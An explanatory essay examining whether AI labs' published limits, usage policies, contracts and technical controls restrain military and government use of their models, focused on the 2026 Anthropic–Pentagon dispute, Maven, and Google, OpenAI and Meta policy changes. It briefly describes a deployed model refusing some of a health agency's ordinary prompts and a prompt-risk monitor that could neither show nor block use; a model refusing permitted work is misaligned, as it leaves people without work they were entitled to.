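# Can an AI lab's public statements substitute for direct involvement in how its models are used?

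## What counts as a public statement, and what counts as direct involvement?

An AI lab can publish a ban on a use of its models and have no means of knowing whether that use occurs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faced this problem in its work for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon). Its terms for that work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these terms were "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic could neither enforce them by technical means nor directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The court's account of what each side could see relies heavily on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, which the government did not rebut. The ruling favored Anthropic but did not settle the legal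 dispute. A month later, a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The question became urgent in 2026 because of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon insisted on an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits. When Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of certain government systems. In the same months, the US military was reportedly using Claude in the war in Iran through a targeting platform that another company had built, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

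### The instruments

A lab can try to limit what customers do with its models in eight main ways, which differ in how directly they act on that use.

Press releases and statements of principle are the furthest from direct involvement. When Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analytics contractor, announced in November 2024 that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude, they wrote that the partnership "facilitates the responsible application of AI". That wording put no duty on anyone. Essays don't impose duties either. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long one that called for "bright red lines" against some government uses of AI. A safety paper is more specific. It reports what a model can do and how it fails, often in a system card, which also describes the lab's tests of the model. An official who reads one may decide that the model is unfit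 for a task, but the decision is still the official's. All of these are public statements in the strict sense, since none binds a customer by itself.

A usage policy lists the uses a lab permits and forbids, and customers accept it with the terms of service. It is partly a public statement, because the lab publishes it, and partly direct involvement, because it binds customers who agree to it. The published version may also differ from the one that applies to a particular customer. The District Court found that by January 2026, the policy for Anthropic's Pentagon work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one and allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

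Contract clauses come next, because the lab negotiates them with a single customer. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft language by email from December 2025 to March 2026. A clause can repeat a ban from the usage policy. Direct involvement begins when a clause also gives the lab rights, such as the right to inspect records or to hear about new uses in advance, because the lab then takes part in decisions about use.

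A technical control acts on the request itself. The lab can train a model to refuse certain tasks, or it can run a classifier, a separate program that scores prompts or outputs and can flag or block them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the court record indicates that anyone meant to restrict the agency, but the control still changed what its staff could do with the model.

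Staff who work on a deployment, such as engineers who help install and adapt a model, may learn what the customer is doing and can object to it, but their presence alone doesn't give them the power to stop it. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) promised the Pentagon "continuing support from our engineers" while it moved to other suppliers, but the offer did not include any say over how the model was used.

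An approval right goes further, since the customer must get the lab's consent before a particular use. Refusing to sell goes furthest, but it also ends the lab's involvement. In 2018, Google left Project Maven, the Pentagon's program to bring AI to its forces, after employees protested. The work continued without Google, and CSIS recounts that Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards.

### Four routes to a government user

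Which of these instruments a lab can use depends partly on how the model reaches the user. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that AI is usually a component rather than a standalone item. A military may acquire it inside a new platform, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software that several systems share. Large language models reach government users by four main routes.

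Under a direct contract, the lab and the agency can negotiate limits on the model's use with each other, although the model may still run on machines that the lab does not operate. For example, in July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

When a lab sells access to its models through a cloud reseller, a second company stands between the lab and the user. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced two Claude models in AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon Web Services reserved for government work, and in an Amazon marketplace for the US intelligence community. The agency buys access from the cloud company, which runs the machines. The lab's rules apply to the agency as terms of the purchase.

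An integrator is a contractor that builds the lab's model into a larger system and supplies that system to the government. For that system, the agency and the lab each have an agreement with the integrator rather than with each other, so the lab's limits apply to the agency only if the integrator passes them on.

The last route is downloaded weights, the files that make up a model. Some labs release them, and anyone can then run the model without the lab's servers. A license may forbid some uses, but the lab has no account to close and may never learn that an agency has a copy.

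The routes overlap. The Pentagon used Claude through Palantir while it also had an agreement with Anthropic. A single deployment can also draw on several suppliers. In the 2026 agreements that put seven companies on the Pentagon's classified networks, Nvidia supplies chips, Microsoft and Amazon supply cloud infrastructure, and Google supplies its Gemini models, according to The Next Web.

### One query on a classified network

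Claude became part of the Pentagon's best-known AI system through the integrator route, which is the hardest to picture. Suppose that in early 2026 an intelligence analyst at a US military command wants to know which vehicles have gathered near a certain bridge.

The analyst types the question into Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that combines drone video, satellite images and other intelligence. Palantir, the prime integrator, holds the Pentagon contract. The contract's ceiling passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office paid for the platform's licenses.

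Maven passes the question to Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects Maven to a language model. The platform can add material to the question, such as a list of objects that image-recognition programs have detected. Two people familiar with the system told Reuters reporters Jeans and Stone that Maven also used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude code. The model may therefore receive a lot of text that the analyst never wrote.

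Claude then computes an answer on machines that Anthropic does not run. Anthropic and Palantir announced in 2024 that Claude was available through Amazon SageMaker, a managed service, inside Palantir's secure environment, which is supported by Amazon's cloud. The environment is accredited at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's level for classified data up to one step below top secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Fortune (2026) also names Palantir and Amazon as the operators of the platforms and cloud services that hosted Claude. The announcement covers Palantir's government business in general, so a given Maven query may run on different machines.

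Anthropic did its part before the model was used in operations. It trained and supplied the model, and its partner accepted the usage policy. The cloud providers and the Pentagon tested the model before approving it for operations. After that, according to the District Court, Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

The answer returns through Palantir's software to the analyst's screen. A source in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software, with no connection to anything that could issue a weapon command. Maven does have such a connection. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, and orders the strike, all in one interface. People make that decision in software that Anthropic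 neither supplies nor operates. If the analyst's question had been part of a forbidden use, Anthropic would have learned of it only from Palantir, the Pentagon or a journalist.

### What influence means, and how to test for it

Influence means making the user act differently than they otherwise would have. Compliance with a limit is, by itself, weak evidence of influence. If the Pentagon never intended to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, it would comply with a ban on that use even though the ban changed nothing. Influence can also be indirect. A safety paper has influence if it persuades a legislature to pass a law and the law changes how agencies act.

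Outsiders can rarely observe what an agency would have done otherwise, least of all on a classified network. Four questions about the instrument are easier to answer:

1. Can the lab see the use?
2. Can the lab prevent the use?
3. Does a breach cost the user anything?
4. Can the lab itself drop the limit at will?

A model can have a monitor that doesn't let the lab see or stop how the model is used. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security customers, ran with a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

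Penalties matter most when a lab fails to prevent a user from breaking a limit. The user might lose access to the model, owe damages or face public embarrassment. Each of these depends on somebody finding out, so even a severe penalty may do little to deter misuse if the lab cannot see the use and nobody else has a reason to report it.

The last question is whether the lab will keep its own commitments when customers and competitors put pressure on it. During talks that began in fall 2025, Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions on Pentagon use but kept two. A lab can revise a web page in an afternoon, and it can waive most contract terms that exist for its own benefit. Behavior trained into a model takes longer to undo once the customer has a copy, because the lab must train a replacement and the customer must install it.

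### General limits and operational decisions

Much of the argument in 2026 concerned the difference between general limits and operational decisions, which are easy to confuse. A lab sets a general limit when it rules out a category of use, such as mass domestic surveillance, in advance and for every mission. It makes an operational decision when it judges whether its model may be used in a particular raid or strike. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", but Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

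The Pentagon's more practical complaint was about borderline cases. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* said there was considerable gray area around both categories and that negotiating individual uses with a supplier was unworkable. The difficulty is real, because someone has to decide whether a given search through Americans' data amounts to mass surveillance. The user's interpretation determines the limit unless the lab makes that decision, which would require it to judge individual cases.

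In two incidents, the line between public statements and direct involvement was unclear. The same official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and had implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines, the uses that a lab says it will not allow. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself. Still, if Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, his worry was reasonable on this point, because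 a lab that must decide on an exception during an operation becomes part of that operation, even when the rule itself is general.

More exact wording would reduce the problem. Goussac and Boulanin urge militaries to turn responsible-use principles into "explicit, testable and contractable requirements" before they invite bids. A hypothetical clause barring searches of Americans' location records without a warrant, for example, would leave less room for dispute than a ban on "mass surveillance". Goussac and Boulanin are advising governments, which write the requirements. A lab can press for such wording when it negotiates directly with the agency, but when its model is supplied through an integrator, it may be negotiating with another contractor instead.

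## Have labs kept their published limits on military use?

Between January 2024 and February 2025, four leading labs loosened their published limits on military use of their models. OpenAI deleted a ban, Anthropic and Meta made exceptions to theirs, and Google withdrew a pledge it had made more than six years earlier. None of them needed anyone's permission to make these changes. Some labs were more open about the change than others, and their later conduct did not always match the new text.

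### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its pledge in June 2018, days after it confirmed that it would not renew its Project Maven contract, according to an Associated Press report carried as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Google published seven principles, which it called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research", and a list of four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

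- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- anything whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Google's 2018 pledge was narrower than its reputation suggests. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The limit on weapons also depended largely on a technology's principal purpose, so it hardly restricted general-purpose products. In December 2022, Google won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. Selling cloud services to the military did not clearly break the pledge.

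Google had also reserved "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", and it used that freedom on February 4, 2025, when it replaced the four items with three broad tenets about innovation, responsibility and collaboration. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the items had still been online on January 30. In a post titled *Responsible AI*, Google justified the change by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks of their own. It also cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead and companies should help them with national security.

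Under the new text, Google promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. This is looser than the old list because a weapon could pass that assessment, whereas the list ruled out weapons however useful they might be. Google did not mention in the post that it was dropping its pledges on weapons and surveillance. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless", and *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the US privacy group EPIC, described the change as a broken promise.

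Nobody outside Google had an obvious legal way to stop it from changing its principles. The principles were not a contract, so no other party could sue over a breach. A company can be liable under US consumer-protection and securities law for misdescribing what it is doing, but usually not for changing a policy and publishing the new version.

Google's conduct in 2026 does not fully match either text. In February it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to develop voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported, based on records its journalists had seen, that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". A fuller reprint, UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*,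 adds that later stages called for "launch to termination". A Google spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the review.

If the ethics review did decide the matter, Google acted on a limit it no longer published. The 2018 list would probably have excluded the project, while the 2025 text left the decision to Google.

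In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was providing access to existing models rather than developing custom ones, and that it still supported a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". The Next Web describes Google's position as a distinction between selling general-purpose access and building specific weapons.

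Google drew this line before the 2026 agreement. Its 2018 principles listed whether it was providing general-purpose tools or custom solutions as one consideration, and it repeated the point in 2025. Until 2025, though, Google also had a flat ban on weapons. General-purpose models have also become far more useful to militaries since 2018, so a rule that treats them leniently now permits much more.

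After deleting its published limits on military use, Google still proposed contract language to restrict domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons during the 2026 talks, according to The Information. A lab can privately seek restrictions it has publicly dropped, although the wording it gets may do little to bind the customer.

### OpenAI's move from a ban to case-by-case approval

OpenAI's usage policy once banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On January 10, 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare". In the new version, it told users not to harm themselves or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. OpenAI had not announced the change, which became widely known through The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). In its list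 of revisions, OpenAI wrote only that it had updated the policy that day "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

OpenAI gave two reasons for changing its policy. A spokesperson first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national-security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. OpenAI told Army Technology that it was already working with DARPA to secure open-source software, and that it had been unclear whether the old policy allowed such work.

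The second reason is partly persuasive, since a ban on "military and warfare" could easily prohibit a project to protect software that hospitals and power companies use. An exception for defensive cybersecurity would have solved that problem, but OpenAI removed the whole ban. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law", and pointed out that much weapons development is lawful.

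It is hard to know how much the ban restrained anyone. In 2023, OpenAI was unwilling to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. Outsiders also had no clear legal basis for objecting to its removal, because the policy placed duties on customers rather than on OpenAI, and customers had little reason to complain about being allowed to do more. An unofficial copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) includes a warning that the policies "may change as we learn more about use and abuse of our models".

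OpenAI has since restored some limits in a different form. The October 29 version of its *Usage policies* (2025) required customers to get the company's review and approval for national-security use. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI published principles for such work and said in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that they also covered its existing work with the Pentagon. Under these principles, OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade legal oversight. The same document leaves considerable room for military work. It does not exclude offensive operations as such, and targeting is "not categorically disallowed", although systems that automate much of it need closer scrutiny.

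The current policy, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on November 20 and incorporates those principles. Its general rules prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use", and customers still need approval for national-security, intelligence or law-enforcement purposes. OpenAI may also exempt a particular partner from some of the rules.

The January 2024 change therefore removed a ban on a whole field of use, and OpenAI later replaced it with a rule under which it decides each case. This gives the company more say over individual uses than a ban it might not enforce, but it gives outsiders less to check. OpenAI expects its decisions to form a body of "case law", but it has committed to sharing those precedents only with the company and has made no such commitment to the public.

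### Exceptions for chosen customers

Anthropic and Meta took another route. They left their general bans in place and exempted selected government users.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on June 6 of that year, prohibited customers from producing or designing weapons. It also banned tracking people without their consent, including through "battlefield management applications". The same document let Anthropic relax these bans by agreeing to different restrictions with government customers, if the safeguards were adequate "in Anthropic's judgment".

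Anthropic limited its first exceptions, announced in mid-2024, to legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis by selected agencies. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomacy to work. Anthropic said the exceptions would enable beneficial uses that its general policy would have blocked. It kept its bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the lower levels on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model's capabilities are.

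Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, online in December 2025, lists what the company considers before it relaxes a rule for an agency. The criteria include the agency's legal authorities, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight it faces. The page repeats that the other restrictions remain, including the one on domestic surveillance.

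The help page was a poor guide to the Pentagon's terms. The District Court found that by January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations. The page and the policy are consistent if "malicious" cyber operations exclude those that a government lawfully authorizes. But a reader of the page would have thought that government exceptions went little further than intelligence analysis.

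Anthropic also entered the drone-swarm contest that Google left. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic submitted its proposal during the negotiations over its red lines. The Pentagon did not select the proposal. According to UAS Vision, Anthropic had concluded that its proposal did not cross those lines and would have helped with developing and testing the technology. That may be right, because a system that turns a commander's spoken orders into instructions for drones need not choose targets itself. Still, anyone relying on the companies' published texts would have predicted both decisions wrongly, since Anthropic's general policy banned the design of weapons and Google had deleted its weapons pledge.

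Like OpenAI, Anthropic had the right to change its own rules. Anthropic (2024) made its usage policy part of its terms for customers who used Claude through Google's cloud, and under those terms the policy "may be updated by Anthropic". The clause on government exceptions was still in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* in June 2026. The public has no role in deciding whether an agency's safeguards are adequate.

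The acceptable use policy in the license for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, prohibited military and warfare uses. In November 2024, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US agencies working on defense and national security and to their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It argued that American open models should support US security and stay ahead of Chinese ones. Anyone could already download the weights, so Meta was mainly giving these users permission to use them for defense and national security. As the licensor, Meta could waive its own restriction, and no outside party had a contractual right to enforce it.

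### How companies score on voluntary commitments

Four histories are a small sample, and journalists and critics notice reversals more readily than kept promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader check. It scored all 16 companies that made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House, starting in July 2023. Those commitments did not cover military use, so the study is evidence about how reliably companies keep such promises in general, not about whether they keep their limits on military use.

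Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own public documents through 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers scored every company independently. They agreed in 75.6% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

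The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Palantir scored 37%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The researchers suggest that the early signers' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, high scores partly reflect what companies would have done anyway.

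Among the results the study highlights, the companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper reports the average score as both 17% and 22.9%, but its company-by-company account supports the lower figure.

Fifteen of the 16 companies had published the uses for which their models were inappropriate. But only two, Google and Inflection, had shown that they gave their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse, enough resources or authority to act.

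These scores measure disclosure, so they may understate what companies do. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security practices private. The scores can also overstate what companies do. Most companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio, in many cases because they made no models that produce them. Companies also received credit for a constructive step even when their other conduct conflicted with it. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to the commitments themselves, which were vague and included no monitoring mechanism.

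An earlier, less systematic check had a similar result. One year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described adherence as "patchy".

### The case for limits that can change

A lab that revises a limit has not necessarily acted in bad faith. Google wrote its 2018 list before governments could buy general-purpose language models. OpenAI's ban may have blocked defensive work that few people would object to, and Anthropic's first exceptions covered uses such as finding trafficking victims. In its *Usage policy update*, Anthropic calls its policy "a living document", which is sensible when the technology changes every few months. If a lab could never relax its rules, it would also have a reason to publish fewer of them.

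Some limits have lasted, too. Google kept its list for six years and eight months. How much that proves depends on what the company gave up to keep it, and for much of that time Google had no general-purpose model that the Pentagon was eager to use in classified work. Anthropic provides better evidence, because it gave up the Pentagon's business rather than drop two of its restrictions. But it had already conceded most of the others, so its record is a good reason to trust those two limits and a weaker reason to trust the rest of its policy.

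The third defense is that an open revision lets employees, customers and legislators see the change and respond to it. Labs have become better at making changes visible. Anthropic keeps its 2024 policy online, marked as replaced. OpenAI published its latest changes about a month before they took effect, and this time its list of revisions mentioned national security. In January 2024, readers had to compare OpenAI's old and new pages to discover that it had removed the military ban.

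This kind of openness works much better for rules that apply to everyone than for exceptions, which now cover most military use. OpenAI's current policy allows exceptions for partners but doesn't list who has them. In Anthropic's case, the public learned more about what the Pentagon was allowed to do from the District Court's ruling than from the company's help page.

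## Can a lab enforce its terms of use?

Customers accept a lab's usage policy as part of a contract, so if they breach it, the lab can close their account or, in principle, sue. Labs do close accounts, but they have hardly ever sued, partly because they would have trouble winning. Labs also disagree about how much protection these policies offer. When OpenAI defended its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, it criticized other labs for having "relied primarily on usage policies" in national-security work.

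### What usage policies forbid

Most developers have never explicitly banned military uses. For *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies, current as of April 2024, of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other software is built. Klyman coded each policy line by line and found 127 distinct prohibitions in total. Bans on misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but only seven developers explicitly banned weapons-related content: the research institute AI2, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. Klyman also counts seven bans on surveillance but names only five of the developers in the text: AI2, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

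Google is missing from the weapons list because Klyman did not find an explicit weapons ban in its policy for people who used its generative models. Google's 2018 pledge on weapons was still in force, but it applied to Google's own projects.

A later comparison, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It covered the public terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. Only Anthropic and OpenAI prohibited users from developing weapons. They also had extensive restrictions on surveillance and criminal-justice uses, while Google had a single clause about tracking people without their consent.

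All 30 policies in Klyman's sample prohibit illegal content. That rule helps against criminals, but it does little to restrict a military that acts within the law. A policy with no specific limit on military use gives that military roughly the same freedom as an "any lawful use" clause.

Even an explicit ban may be hard to apply. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, calls the labs' military policies vague and changeable. Her *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* discusses the Pentagon's drone-swarm trial, which involved OpenAI's openly released models. OpenAI told Bloomberg that this use would have to comply with its usage policy. Shoker points out that the policy could plausibly be read in more than one way, depending on whether turning a commander's voice into digital instructions counts as helping to build a weapon. A judge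 would have to resolve that ambiguity before deciding whether anyone had broken the rule.

### The legal case against a user

The most thorough analysis of whether a lab could win in court is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. They examined the claims a lab could bring under US law and concluded that most would face serious obstacles.

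The lab must first show that the user entered into a contract, which is usually easy. Most US courts hold people to a website's terms if they used the site after reasonable notice, such as a conspicuous link. Anthropic asks people to accept its terms when they create a Claude account, and Meta does the same before an official download of Llama. Proving a contract is harder when someone gets a model elsewhere. People regularly re-upload open models with the license altered or missing, and whoever downloads one of those copies may never have agreed to the lab's terms.

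Copyright would put the lab in a stronger position, because it binds even people who never accepted the terms. The owner of a copyrighted program can license it on conditions, and a user who copies it outside those conditions may infringe the copyright. But Henderson and Lemley doubt that labs own anything they could license in this way. The US Copyright Office does not register material that a machine produces without creative input from a human author, which rules out many model outputs. Labs also tend to assign to users any rights the labs might have in the outputs.

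The model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An automated training process sets them, so they probably lack a human author too. They also work like a procedure, and US copyright does not protect procedures.

Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled software, which courts protect even though it is also a long string of numbers that few people can read. A compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, they argue, whereas nobody writes the weights. The lab may own the copyright in the software that runs the model, but users can usually replace that software.

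Without copyright, the lab has to rely mainly on contract law, which in the US is state law. This exposes its terms to preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Copyright Act preempts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and can do so even for material that copyright does not protect. Otherwise, a company could use its terms of service to control material that Congress had left free for anyone to copy.

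Courts disagree about how far preemption goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a simple contract between two parties was not equivalent to copyright and could be enforced.
- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics. Genius had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms.
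- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed claims over the copying of public social-media posts. The judge objected that X was trying to set up a private copyright system through its terms.

Under these cases, bans on using a model's outputs to train a competitor are the most vulnerable to preemption, because they restrict copying. Terms against harmful uses have a better chance of surviving because they restrict what people do with the model. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing the leaders of a disinformation campaign who had copied text from ChatGPT onto social media. The copying would support preemption, but OpenAI could argue that it was really objecting to the campaign's purpose. By the same reasoning, a precise ban on weapons design or on tracking people would probably survive more easily than most other terms.

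The lab would then have to prove its loss. Contract damages normally compensate the party that sues, while the harm from misuse often falls on someone else. If a company uses a model to track people without their consent, those people are harmed, but the lab has still received its fee. Henderson and Lemley expect damages to be hard to calculate, especially when the lab disclaims ownership of the outputs. In the *Bright Data* case, the court held that X had not shown an injury from the copying of posts it did not own. An injunction, a court order to stop the misuse, might be more useful to a lab than money, but it is unclear what remedies a court would grant.

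Finally, a contract binds only the people who made it, so someone who gets a model's outputs from a customer has promised the lab nothing. This is a serious weakness when a model reaches an agency through other companies. Cloud companies and other distributors have their own usage policies, and Klyman found little evidence that they had built tools to enforce the developers' policies. Amazon's cloud service, for example, offered models from seven developers, including Amazon. Anthropic's list of prohibitions matched each of the other developers' lists on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories, so Amazon would have needed to run several different systems to enforce every developer's rules.

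Anti-hacking laws are unlikely to fill these gaps. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate the federal anti-hacking statute merely by misusing information they were entitled to access. Henderson and Lemley conclude that breaking a public website's terms is therefore not enough for a claim under that statute.

### From account bans to lawsuits

When Henderson and Lemley wrote in late 2024, they knew of no lab that had sought damages or an injunction over misuse, though labs had suspended accounts. OpenAI, for example, banned a developer after a political group used its model to imitate the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. But the public knew little about how often labs did this. Klyman cites transparency reports in which 10 of 14 developers disclosed some details about enforcement. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action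 under its generative AI policy.

Developers had good opportunities to sue. People had used Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model, to make sexual images of others without their consent, despite license terms that would prohibit this. The San Francisco City Attorney sued website operators over such images, but the models' developers did not. Henderson and Lemley suggest that labs avoid suing because a ruling that enforces terms of use could help people who want to sue them. Labs train their models on material copied from websites, sometimes possibly against those sites' terms. Cost is a weaker explanation, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world.

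In July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using its Grok model to generate child sexual abuse material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as the first such case. In August, xAI also sued an Arkansas photographer accused of making sexual images of minors from his clients' photographs. *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports xAI's argument that the photographer bears full legal responsibility for the material.

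xAI has its own reasons to want that ruling. As Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) emphasized after the first suit, the company faces lawsuits over the same kind of material. This fits Klyman's argument that usage policies move responsibility from the developer to the user. Meta's Llama licenses do so explicitly, by making users cover any claims that third parties bring against Meta over their use of the model.

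The xAI cases show that a lab will take a user to court, at least when the lab itself could be liable. They are much weaker evidence that a lab could enforce a limit on military use, because the alleged conduct is a serious crime whatever xAI's terms say, and the defendants are private individuals. Even if xAI won completely, it would remain unclear whether a court would stop a customer from doing something that only the contract forbids.

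### Open weights

A lab that releases its model's weights can no longer enforce its terms by closing accounts, its most practical sanction. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used Meta's Llama 2 to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work. Some of them belonged to institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. Meta's license prohibited military uses, and the company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorized. That same month, Meta gave US defense agencies permission to use Llama.

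Meta could do little else. It could declare the license terminated, but the researchers would still have the files. To win a suit for breach of contract, it would have to show that they had accepted the license rather than got the files elsewhere. It would then need a Chinese military institute to obey an American judgment. A copyright claim would require Meta to own a copyright in the weights, which is doubtful.

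Meta had already tried to use copyright law to control Llama, sending takedown requests in 2023 over unofficial copies of the model. Henderson and Lemley report that it eventually gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the requests. In the case of the ChatBIT researchers, Meta's license worked much like a public statement, in that it let the company say it disapproved.

In Klyman's sample, developers of open models nevertheless prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for developers that kept their weights private. One explanation Klyman offers is that a developer gives up less by banning a use when it cannot enforce the ban against individual users.

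Many open models have no usage policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, a document in which the developer describes the model and its limitations, but only 21.2% had a usage policy. The second figure leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models because Alibaba has published a policy for them but doesn't mention it in their cards or licenses. Including them would raise the figure to about 40%.

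Chae and colleagues argue that model cards cannot replace a usage policy. A developer can use a card to warn the next developer about a risk, but the card does not forbid anything or establish who is responsible for misuse. Many of the warnings are also too general to help. For example, a developer may write that the model could generate harmful content but not explain what they tested or when the safeguards failed.

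Standard open-source licenses make the problem worse. About 61% of the models had permissive licenses, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT, which grant broad rights to use, change and share the model. If a developer publishes a ban on military use alongside such a license, the two conflict, and Chae and colleagues expect that the license will often override the ban.

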